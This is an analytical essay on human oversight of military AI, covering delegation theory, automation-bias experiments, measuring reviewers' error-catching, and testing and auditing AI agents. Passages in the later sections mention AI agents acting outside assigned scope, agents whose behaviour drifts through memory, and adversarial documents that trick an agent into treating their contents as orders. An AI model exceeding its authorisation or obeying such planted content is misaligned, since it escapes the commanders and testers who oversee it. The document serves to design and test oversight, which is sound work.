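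Aghion and Tirole give two main reasons for delegating formal authority to a subordinate. He tries harder when the boss can't overrule him, and he finds the job more attractive. Neither reason applies to software, but speed, lost communications, and honesty about who is choosing are still good reasons to delegate formal authority to it.

The model gives a rough estimate of the value of a nominal approval step. The right to overrule matters only when both sides are informed and disagree. If B is the value of the commander's favourite option, and neither side changes its effort, keeping the right is worth Ee(1 − α)B to her. With e and α both at 0.9, this is about 7% of B if she has time to check, but less than 1% if she doesn't. An approval step at which she almost never checks anything is therefore barely better for her than open delegation, and it gives outsiders a false idea of who chose.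 But these figures assume that a bad choice does no harm beyond the missed gain. If the harm from a wrong strike is 20 times the value of a good one, the right is worth about 19% of B even to a hurried commander, because of the few mistakes she catches. This is a strong reason to keep the approval step for lethal force while giving it up for tasks such as moving data between servers.

Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement between keeping authority and giving it away, which they call contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior can stop him later. Stopping him causes some loss, and she does it only when she discovers that letting him continue would cause a large one. This is a fair description of a human on the loop, including the weakness that she has to discover the problem in time.

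Limits are also hard to draw in computer networks, where Salmond and colleagues want them. They stress that small changes there can have dramatic effects, and that operations often cross jurisdictions and blur the line between local and strategic matters. A node could stay inside the network its commander assigned it and still interrupt a service that a hospital depends on.

Hepworth and colleagues propose a more modest division of labour, which they call meaningful human command. The commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine works out how to do the job. They sum this up as "human command, AI-supported control". They contrast it with meaningful human control, which requires a person to oversee a system directly, understand what it is doing and be able to intervene. They think meaningful human control gives up much of the benefit of autonomy and may be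 impossible when the enemy is jamming the link. Kate Devitt had earlier used the term "meaningful human command" for her advance directives, but Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command.

A fictional rescue illustrates the idea. A soldier is badly wounded, and because sending an aircraft is too dangerous, the commander uses a driverless vehicle. The vehicle's software offers a fast route in the open, a partly covered track and a slow, well-hidden path. The commander tries out different settings, picks the covered track, and orders the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If a detour will add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander with a recommendation. Later a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander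 hears about it when the vehicle is partway round, and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues see this as mission command working as it should, since a good human subordinate would have done the same. The comparison with people supports their view better than the other two, because armies want officers to depart from a plan when the facts change. But an approval that arrives halfway through the detour is too late to be much of a decision. Hepworth and colleagues also concede that the mutual trust that mission command relies on doesn't apply to machines, and they replace it with confidence based on training, testing and certification. A sergeant who took the detour would have to explain himself if the soldier died on the way, but for the vehicle, Hepworth and colleagues place accountability at the level of the whole unit. That is hard to reconcile with an Australian doctrine that gives command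 to one person.

The commander could have avoided most of this by adding a sentence to the order that allowed detours of up to 10% if the radio failed. The vehicle would then have taken the same road with permission, and nobody would need to argue about whether it had authority of its own.

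## Experiments on how people treat machine recommendations

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a commander checks a proposal for as long as checking is worth her time. Real people may check less. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission). People can also reject good advice because it came from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Researchers have looked for both tendencies in military tasks, though often with civilian participants.

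### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

Horowitz and Kahn preregistered their hypotheses and gave an aircraft identification task to 9,016 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). Michael Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who defends the wording of Directive 3000.09.

Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of ten or seven seconds. After most answers, a "team member" made a recommendation, and participants could keep their first answer or switch. The experimenters randomly described the team member as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomized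 whether the recommendation was right.

People switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts a first answer about half the time, so they followed the advice in at most 46% of disagreements. After AI advice, the estimated switching rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge of, familiarity with and experience using AI, 25% for those around the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

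The curve is fairly shallow, and it counts all switches equally, whether a person corrected a mistake or abandoned a right answer. Many participants also had good reason to take advice from any source. During practice, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than chance, even with no time limit and nothing hidden. Among people who did badly in practice, a stronger AI background was associated with better use of AI advice, with the share of switches that fixed a mistake rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

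In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). In the easier rounds, where a careful person could verify the answer, the civilians switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong AI advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, the estimates were 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets.

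Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the gap. That is possible, but their regression doesn't support the obvious version of this explanation, because neither AI background nor practice scores significantly predicted who followed wrong advice. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

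Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, which would make under-reliance far more common than automation bias. These figures are probably too high. They describe counting only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, which should be about half of the easy rounds with AI advice. But the cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the number expected for all of those rounds (236 cadets × 5 easy rounds × 4/9 with AI advice ≈ 524). If the total includes rounds in which cadet and AI agreed from the start, many of the "rejections" came from cadets who were already right and had nothing to change.

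Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often for a helper described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to civilians. Kahn and colleagues treat this as good calibration. The cadets responded sensibly to the only information they had, but the two kinds of helper were wrong equally often, so the description was worthless for judging accuracy. An officer who trusts well-tested systems depends heavily on whoever writes the test report.

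### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference than this. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 undergraduates, then repeated it online with 423 American adults. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each, with a tick marking enemies and a tilde marking civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

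After the participant answered and rated their confidence, a robot gave its answer. It had introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the decision was theirs. In fact, it processed no images and disagreed with half of all answers. The participant then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. To make people take this seriously, the experimenters had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. The experimenters had also told participants that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so that never firing wasn't a safe choice.

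The students reversed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed, and the online adults did so 67.3% of the time. Almost nobody changed their mind when it agreed.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decision about firing went against the first identification, after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |

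The robot's appearance hardly mattered. A life-sized machine in the room had no more influence than a projection of it. Online, people changed their minds in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a plain device that displayed its verdict in a text box. This matters for headquarters software, which usually looks more like the text box.

Initial confidence made more difference. Students who kept their answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, while those who changed it had rated theirs at 49. Changing their answer didn't make them more confident. Participants in both experiments were also more reluctant to reverse a judgment that the people below were civilians than a judgment that they were enemies, so they would have been less likely to follow the software's advice to strike than its advice not to.

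Participants would have had difficulty working out that the robot was faulty from how often it disagreed with them, though Holbrook and colleagues suggest they might have done so. It disagreed in six of 12 trials. A competent robot would have disagreed in about five, if it and the participant were each right 72% of the time and made their mistakes independently. Nobody learned during the task whether any answer was right, so the experiment measures how much people trust an unfamiliar machine that they can't check. Online participants rated the robot as more capable than themselves without any evidence that it was.

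### Time pressure and habits that outlast the software

When the US Navy was preparing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that can be redirected in flight, the engineer Mary Cummings worked on the interface for its controllers. Tests of a simple decision aid suggested that more automation didn't necessarily improve controllers' performance and could lead to automation bias. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), Cummings then urged designers to treat accountability as part of their job.

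Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, tested whether people planning missile strikes rely more on automation when they are short of time. Under time pressure, participants used it significantly more often, but how they solved the problem didn't change significantly. This doesn't clearly support the usual claim that hurried officers stop thinking, though a null result from one experiment doesn't rule it out.

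Wrong advice can also affect people's decisions after they stop using the software. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes three experiments in which people did a classification task with help from an AI that made systematic errors. They accepted its errors and kept making the same ones without it. In the third experiment, these mistakes didn't decline over the unassisted trials, and they spread to ambiguous cases. A headquarters that switches off a faulty program may therefore also need to retrain its analysts.

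### What officers say they trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed senior officers studying at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the services will draw many of their generals and admirals. The survey, reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents rate imaginary products with randomly chosen features so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. Each officer rated nine imaginary AI technologies, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

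Civilian deaths affected officers' trust in AI most, with average trust falling to 0.47 for technologies with the highest civilian toll. Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with a person. Officers also trusted AI less when they had to do everything manually, so they didn't simply want as much human control as possible. Trust was 0.67 under international regulation and 0.66 under American regulation, so the officers seem to have wanted rules without caring much who wrote them, although Lushenko emphasises international regulation.

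This is useful evidence about attitudes among people who will actually choose and supervise such systems. Whether it applies to the war room is less clear, because the officers read about Army forces adopting a new technology in a large war. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko described his research as about partnering with these capabilities "on the battlefield". He acknowledges that the survey can't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis.

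Stated trust may also be a poor guide to what officers do. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warned that officers can endorse technologies they don't trust. An officer might do so because she has no alternative or because her superiors have already decided. She may also say she distrusts a program but approve nearly everything it suggests.

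People seem especially suspicious of moral advice from machines. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, compared participants who had a robot adviser with others who had a human one. Those with the robot often denied that it understood right and wrong, even when they agreed with it. One called it "useful for intel" but didn't much trust its advice. Nobody in the robot group reported following it blindly, but this is only mildly reassuring because people who do so are unlikely to describe themselves that way.

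### Why the approval rate is a poor measure

Outside an experiment, the easiest measure is how often officers approve the software's recommendations. Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. An officer who rejects two of the wrong ones and one of the 90 right ones approves 97% of the recommendations but catches 20% of the errors.

You can tell very little from a reviewer's approval rate about what share of the errors they catch. With 10 wrong recommendations out of 100, someone who rejected three at random would approve 97% and catch 3% of the errors on average, while someone who rejected three wrong ones would also approve 97% but catch 30%. A reviewer with perfect judgment would approve 90%.

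Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates two things that both affect the approval rate. It assumes that a reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about each recommendation and rejects it if her suspicion is strong enough. **Sensitivity** is how much more suspicious she tends to be of wrong recommendations than of right ones. **Response bias** is how suspicious she has to be before she rejects a recommendation.

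Let H be the share of wrong recommendations she rejects and F the share of right ones she rejects. If the feelings follow normal distributions with equal spread, then

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F), and response bias c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. For this reviewer, H is 0.20 and F is 1/90, which gives z-values of −0.84 and −2.29. Her sensitivity is therefore about 1.4 and her bias about 1.6. A sensitivity of zero means that she can't tell right from wrong recommendations at all, and a positive bias means that she leans towards approving.

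| Reviewer | Wrong ones rejected (of 10) | Right ones rejected (of 90) | Approval rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer above | 2 | 1 | 97% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Equally perceptive, readier to reject | 7 | 16 | 77% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Rejects at random (average) | 0.3 | 2.7 | 97% | 0 | 1.9 |

The first two reviewers are equally good at spotting trouble, but the second refuses strikes on weaker suspicion. Which one a commander should prefer depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a good strike scores 1 and a wrong one scores −20. The first reviewer approves 89 good strikes and eight wrong ones, for a total of −71, which is worse than the 0 for refusing every strike. The second approves 74 good strikes and three wrong ones, for a total of +14.

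The two reviewers also need different remedies. The first could improve a lot just by lowering her threshold for rejecting recommendations, and an order or a change in how her superiors treat refusals might get her to do so. The second, who rejects at random, needs better information, more time or more training. Telling her to be more sceptical would only make her reject more good recommendations.

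Both measures require knowing which recommendations were wrong, which is often hard to establish after a real strike. They also require many errors to give a precise estimate. A reviewer who catches 2 of 10 errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

### When deference is justified

A reviewer with low sensitivity might still be right to approve nearly everything if the software is much better than she is. The aircraft and drone experiments can't show this because the experimenters made the advice random, so a habit of approval that would serve people well with a good system looks like a bias.

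For a choice between two answers, the reasoning is simple. Let a be the chance that the person is right and s the chance that the software is right, and suppose they make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it's the software is

s(1 − a) / [s(1 − a) + a(1 − s)].

This is above one half whenever s is greater than a. A student in Holbrook's first experiment who was right 72% of the time had no way of telling how accurate her robot was. She should have given way to a robot that was right 90% of the time, because it would have been right in 78% of their disagreements. The actual robot was right half the time, so she should never have given way to it, because her own answer would have been right in 72% of their disagreements.

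So someone is justified in deferring to the software when she has good evidence that it does better than she does in conditions like the present ones. An average from a test in clear weather isn't much help in fog, or against an enemy who has started using decoys. The formula also doesn't work if her judgment and the software's recommendation rely on the same faulty information, because their errors are then no longer independent.

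A person can be right to accept the software's identification and still not have enough reason to attack. A 78% chance that the software is right is a good reason for the student to give up her own identification, but it is well below the 95% she would need before firing if a wrong strike does 20 times as much harm as a good one does good. She should look again, ask someone else or hold fire. Most experiments on advice leave out these options, although a careful officer would often choose one of them.

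Ignoring software that is right can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew relied on their own judgment instead.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a recommendation, or showing it only on request, and cite an earlier experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust in advice about planning healthy meals. But their own participants had to commit to an answer before the robot gave its view, and most still reversed it when the robot disagreed. Committing to an answer first evidently isn't enough if the person has no further evidence to consult. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the best designs encouraged people to verify advice independently, while simplistic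 or mentally demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust. Showing a commander the original image may therefore help more than giving her a paragraph of reasons.

### From experiments to a headquarters

The West Point results suggest that civilian figures don't apply directly to trained staff. But cadets aren't experienced targeting officers, and Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a set of case studies from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots, so training isn't a complete defence.

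The length of the task is a bigger difference. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes over the whole survey, and half the recommendations they saw were wrong. An officer on a night shift might approve recommendations for hours without seeing a bad one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a system is wrong once in 200 cases, reviewers could therefore miss its errors more often than the experiments suggest. But an officer who uses one program for months may learn where it fails, which nobody could do in 12 trials without feedback.

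Real consequences might make an officer check a recommendation more carefully, for fear of killing civilians, or less carefully, for fear of letting an attacker escape. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger. Holbrook's participants said they took the task seriously, but they knew that nobody would die, and they faced no investigation.

Military decisions also usually involve several people. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each caught 20% of errors independently, about half the errors would get past all three. Many more would get through if each assumed that the others had checked. Procedures matter as much as psychology. Kahn and colleagues point out that a force could order its staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, and the resulting mistakes would come from the order rather than from anyone's bias.

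The aircraft experiments could measure only errors of commission, because participants who received no recommendation in a round had no chance to revise their first answer. They don't show how people behave when the software leaves something out, such as the plan a commander would have preferred. To find that out, an experimenter would have to remove the best option from the list and count how many officers ask for it.

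## Exercises, acceptance tests and audits of human oversight

A military can run that experiment on its own staff, in an exercise or in the acceptance tests a system has to pass before forces use it. Testing the real officers, software and procedures removes some of the doubts about cadets and online volunteers. But the organisers have to measure the right things, and it is easy to run an impressive exercise that never gives anyone a reason to refuse.

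### What a test of oversight has to measure

In an exercise, a headquarters might work an eight-hour shift while the software makes 200 recommendations, ten of which contain errors planted by the organisers. One relies on an image that is three days old, and another gives a task to a unit whose commander has no authority for it. Because the organisers know which recommendations are wrong, they can count how many errors the officers catch and how many good recommendations they reject, neither of which can be worked out from the approval rate alone.

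To prevent a bad strike, an officer has to notice the error and have the time and information to refuse. The refusal then has to reach the machine, and the machine has to halt the strike.

| What to measure | How to measure it | What could make the result look too good |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Plant errors of several kinds and count how many officers catch | The errors are obvious, or so common that officers expect them |
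| Time and information | Find out how long an unhurried officer needs to discover each error, then compare this with the time the exercise allows | The organisers assume that officers looked at an image because it was one click away |
| Ability to stop | Order a halt at unannounced moments and time how long the machine takes to stop | The radio link is perfect throughout |
| Obedience | Refuse a task, or withdraw permission halfway through, and search the logs for later actions towards the same end | The organisers check only what the program reports about itself |

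Small losses at each step compound. If officers notice 70% of the planted errors, refuse in time in 80% of those cases and get the refusal through 95% of the time, and the software obeys 99% of the refusals it receives, about 53% of the bad actions are prevented (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.99). Perfect obedience would raise that by only half a percentage point, while noticing 90% of the errors would raise it by 15 points.

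That calculation covers only actions that the software submits to a person. If the software acts without submitting the action first, the officer's vigilance makes no difference. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute in 2026 found AI agents acting outside their assigned scope, so a force has to test whether its software stays within its limits.

Measuring time separately helps identify the right remedy. If an unhurried analyst needs four minutes to discover that an image is old, and the exercise allows 90 seconds for each recommendation, a low catch rate isn't evidence of carelessness. More training would help little, and the headquarters should handle fewer recommendations an hour.

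The test of stopping should also measure how long stopping takes, not just whether it works. An officer might take five seconds to find the right control, the message two seconds to arrive and the drone four seconds to break off. That officer, though nominally on the loop, could not stop a strike during the last 11 seconds before impact.

Exercises can also compare how fast software and a human staff produce plans. If the software produces 30 plans in a minute, 27 of them usable, and the staff produce three in 20 minutes, all usable, the software is ahead on speed and number, but an officer has to catch its three bad plans. Unless the organisers record which plans officers rejected and whether those were the bad ones, the exercise doesn't measure officers' ability to refuse bad plans. It measures authority even less, because the task is only to write plans and nobody has to authorise them.

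### What Directive 3000.09 requires testers to show

In Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense requires "rigorous" verification and validation of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, followed by realistic testing. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it meets its users' needs. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour. These requirements apply however the military buys the weapon, even if it is quickly buying a prototype.

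The directive's closest equivalent to a test of human oversight is a check before fielding. For weapons that need senior review, the reviewing officials must verify that the system, its interface, the doctrine and the training "have been demonstrated to allow" appropriate human judgment. This requirement is good because it covers the people and procedures as well as the machine. But it is easier to show that an arrangement allows judgment than to show that officers exercise it. For example, a console with a clear display and a working refuse button allows judgment even if the officers using it catch only two out of ten planted errors.

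Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from the senior review, and therefore from this check. The services must still test them and certify that their operators have trained to exercise appropriate judgment. The directive treats these weapons more leniently mainly because a person chooses the target, so it is slightly odd that senior officials don't have to confirm that the person chooses well.

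The directive's definition of failure is more demanding because it includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines as causes, alongside jamming, decoys and coding mistakes. If an operator approves a strike on a decoy because the display made it look like a launcher, testers should therefore count this as a system failure rather than exclude it as operator error.

However, there is no pass mark. Minimising failures means reducing them to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, which is reasonable, because a weapon that never fired would have no failures to count. The department treated the pass mark as something researchers still had to work out, since the priorities for further work, which the under secretary for research oversees, include setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

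Testing also continues after a weapon enters service. The directive requires further tests when engineers change the system, to check that critical safety features haven't degraded. The military service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing.

The directive mostly does not cover headquarters software that only recommends targets, but the department's general AI principles call for well-defined uses, testing within those uses throughout a system's life, and a way to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. For Agent Network, the department has also promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues start from this commitment in their study of how far such tests can be trusted.

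### Why ordinary tests fit agents badly

Richard and colleagues collected 26 public documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mainly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO. They extracted 240 testing practices, counting one only if the document described what testers examine, at which stage and against what criterion. They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that these practices rely on, and compared them with seven properties of AI agents, such as keeping a memory between sessions and delegating work to other agents. They found that agents weaken all eight assumptions.

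They also interviewed about a dozen specialists, chosen through personal relationships. They ran no experiments and acknowledge that classified programmes may already have better methods. So their paper makes a fairly good argument about what tests can prove, but it doesn't show that any particular system has failed.

Richard and colleagues use the idea of an assurance case, which consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument connecting the two. For example, a developer might claim that its software never moves a unit that is protecting an attack without asking first, and offer as evidence 500 exercise runs in which it always asked. The argument must then explain why behaviour in the exercise is a good guide to behaviour in a war. They think this argument is the weak part for agents, because the system that fights may differ in important ways from the system that passed the test.

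In one scenario, software that allocates forces makes two proposals. The first would move a maintenance unit from one support area to another. The second would reassign the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. To save time, testers usually group similar cases and try one from each group. Because both proposals reassign a single unit, a tester might try only the harmless one and miss the danger in the other. Grouping cases by whose permission they need would work better, but somebody would first have to write down who may approve what.

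In another scenario, software reorders priorities across several levels of command. The cause might be new intelligence or an error in how the software interprets the commander's intent, and an officer who sees only the new list can't tell which. Exercise organisers could usefully plant this error by giving the software a slightly wrong version of the commander's intent, then see whether anyone asks why the priorities changed.

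After six weeks of operations, an agent may behave differently because of what it has stored in memory, even though its code and version number are unchanged. Rules that require new tests after a declared change would not trigger a retest. Erasing the memory every morning would restore the version that the testers approved, but part of the software's purpose is to keep track of the situation from day to day.

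The last of the eight assumptions testers make is that a human supervisor understands the system well enough to control it and has the awareness, authority and time to step in. Richard and colleagues cite research that gives some reason to doubt this. More automation tends to improve routine performance while making people worse at recovering when it fails. When people supervise remote vehicles or several machines at once, the time available is one of the best predictors of how well they take over, and it often matters more than experience.

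Richard and colleagues don't assess whether current methods can test supervision. Doing so would require studies with human subjects, which they left out, and a stable system. The system must be stable because how far an officer should trust the software depends on its accuracy. If that accuracy drifts from week to week, there is no fixed standard for judging her supervision.

They are more hopeful about narrow claims, especially claims about rules a computer can enforce, for example by checking permission just before a task goes out. Testers can attack the check by submitting thousands of forbidden actions, without waiting for the agent to try one. This works well for a rule such as "send no task to a unit without recorded permission", but nobody knows how to write "stay within the commander's intent" as a rule a computer can enforce.

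A test of obedience should judge what the agent itself did, and testers must read long logs to find that out. Richard and colleagues advise against relying on another AI model to grade these logs when certifying a system. In one experiment they cite, changing an agent's stated reasoning but not its actions raised the grader's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

### How many clean trials are enough

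Even with a perfect log, testers can use a clean record only to put an upper bound on an agent's rate of unauthorised action. Suppose an agent gets 300 chances to exceed its permission and never does. If the trials are independent and the true rate is p, the chance of this record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% when p is 1%. Testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 1%, but they can't rule out 0.9% at that level.

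In general, the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence after n clean trials is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Clean trials | Highest plausible rate | Unauthorised actions in 10,000 tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on the task. It may be excellent for software that schedules fuel deliveries, but ten unauthorised orders in 10,000 would be very bad for software that passes strike orders to drones.

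To show a failure rate below 1%, testers need 299 trials with no failures, or about 473 with one. They also have to count every attempt. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% will get through 300 trials without a failure about once in 20 tries, so a supplier that could run the test 14 times and report only the best result would have an even chance of passing.

All of this depends on the trials being independent, and Richard and colleagues explain why they often aren't. Each step an agent takes affects the next, so an early mistake can affect all the later steps. An agent that remembers earlier trials may also carry an error from one trial to another. When errors are linked this way, testers who use the usual formulas will be too confident.

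The effect can be large. Suppose the 300 trials are 30 scenarios that testers ran ten times each. If the repeats always came out the same way, the testers would have learned no more than from 30 trials, and a rate of 9.5% would still be plausible. With a correlation of 0.5 between repeats, a standard rough correction divides the 300 by 5.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 55 trials and a plausible rate of just over 5%. New scenarios therefore provide much more information than repeats, although they take more work to write.

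Testers could wipe the agent's memory before each trial to make the trials more independent, but all 300 trials would then test an agent on its first day. To learn about an agent that has been running for six weeks, they would need many copies, each with a different six weeks of experience. This is expensive and, as far as public documents show, current rules do not require it.

The calculation also assumes that test conditions resemble those in use, but in war the enemy helps to choose the conditions. If one document in 100,000 could trick an agent into treating its contents as an order, random testing would probably never find it, yet an enemy who discovered it could send it every day. As well as running statistical tests, testers should therefore have skilled people try to make the agent break its limits.

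Tests with people can't come close to these numbers. Software can run 3,000 trials overnight, but planting 3,000 errors at a rate of one in 20 recommendations would require officers to judge 60,000 recommendations. Nobody needs to know an officer's catch rate to a tenth of a percent, though. If a group of officers catches 70 of 100 planted errors, their true rate is probably between about 60% and 79%, which is precise enough to decide whether to rely on them. Testers can measure rare failures in the software but only common ones in people, so testing alone can't show that the two together almost never fail.

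### What the GAO found in ten projects

An audit checks whether an organisation has the rules, plans and staff it is supposed to have, which is cheaper and easier than testing. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit of the Pentagon's use of AI. According to the audit, the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, including the Maven project and automatic target recognition tools.

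The auditors surveyed ten of the department's components, such as military services and defence agencies, and asked each about one project. They compared the projects with six tenets of "Responsible AI" that the department adopted in 2021, on subjects such as governance, testing and trust. The tenets have limited force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they come from a memo, not a department instruction (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

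Four of the ten officials answered that requirements for their projects weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives a stronger version of the first result, in which four officials reported that no requirements matched. A project with some aligned requirements and some unaligned ones would fit only the weaker wording. Neither version shows that the four projects are unsafe, and Czyz noted that some of the ten were at an early stage.

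The answers about monitoring are perhaps more worrying. Monitoring is how anyone would find out that an agent's behaviour had changed in service, and officials who don't know whether agents will be monitored probably aren't designing for it. But the other seven all said that there would be monitoring.

Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which is what a careful team does. It would be useful to know how thoroughly the other four teams had looked. Encouragingly, EconoTimes reported that every component had taken at least one step to apply the tenet on governance, and that nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to.

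We can't estimate a rate for the whole department from these numbers, and GAO cautioned against generalising from its sample. The auditors took one project from each of ten selected components, so a component with 100 projects counted as much as one with five. Even if they had drawn the ten projects at random, four out of ten would be compatible with anything from about 12% to 74% of all projects. Officials also said the real number of projects was probably higher than 378.

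The survey is also somewhat old, since it ran from June to August 2025, almost a year before the department announced Agent Network. In January 2026 Hegseth issued a new AI strategy, which GAO describes as clarifying that Responsible AI means using models free of usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. A future audit could find that more projects comply with "Responsible AI" partly because the term's meaning has changed.

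The findings about staff and plans are firmer because they cover the central office and don't depend on a sample. In 2022 the department set itself 64 tasks for putting the tenets into practice. Four years later, 29 were unfinished, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division responsible had filled three of its ten posts, and officials doubted it would fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council where officials could compare problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, so it was inactive for most of GAO's survey.

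This affects weapons as well as office software. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the same 2022 plan. It also relies on the Pentagon's AI office to help turn the department's principles into testable requirements. If that work is late, testers may be required to test systems without clear criteria for passing. The published accounts don't list the 29 unfinished items, so it isn't certain that they include the ones about testing.

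GAO recommended a formal charter for the council and action on staffing. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* explains that a charter would help the department resolve problems such as inconsistent interpretations of the guidance. The department agreed with both recommendations but hadn't carried them out by 22 October, according to KJZZ.

Both changes would be useful, but neither would show whether oversight works. The reported answers cover requirements, risks, monitoring and committees. A project could do well on all of these even if its operators had never refused a recommendation, or do poorly even if its operators were very alert. To find out whether oversight works, GAO or someone else would have to ask for the results of tests with planted errors, if any exist.

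### Approval that expires

Since an agent can change after it passes a test, Richard and colleagues argue that forces should keep reviewing the decision to field it. They would introduce the agent in stages, monitor its behaviour, periodically remeasure its normal performance and watch for signs that its goals have drifted. Test evidence would expire under conditions set in advance. Where no test can settle a question, a named owner would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

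Such an approval might lapse after 90 days, or earlier if the software gains a new data source, starts tasking a new type of unit, or works faster than it did in the tests. It could also lapse if the officers change. A headquarters whose experienced staff caught 70% of planted errors in March may have different staff by September, and the March result isn't evidence of how well they would do.

The directive already does part of this for weapons. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change enough to fall outside the original approval. But someone has to notice that the change is large enough. Forgetting is much less dangerous when an approval has an end date, because the approval then lapses unless someone acts.

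One objection to retesting is that it takes time, and an approval might run out in the middle of a campaign. Hegseth argued against delay more generally in a January speech, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The concern has some merit, because soldiers may die if they lose a tool that was working well. A force could let a senior officer extend an approval for a short period, with the reasons in writing, though an officer under pressure might well extend it every time.

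Testing also may not slow forces down much in the long run. Some safeguards do slow operations, so Owen Daniels of CSET slightly overstated the case when he told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI". But he is right that the people who use these systems need to know the systems' limits. An officer who has seen a program fail in an exercise is better placed to use it than one who has only read the manual.

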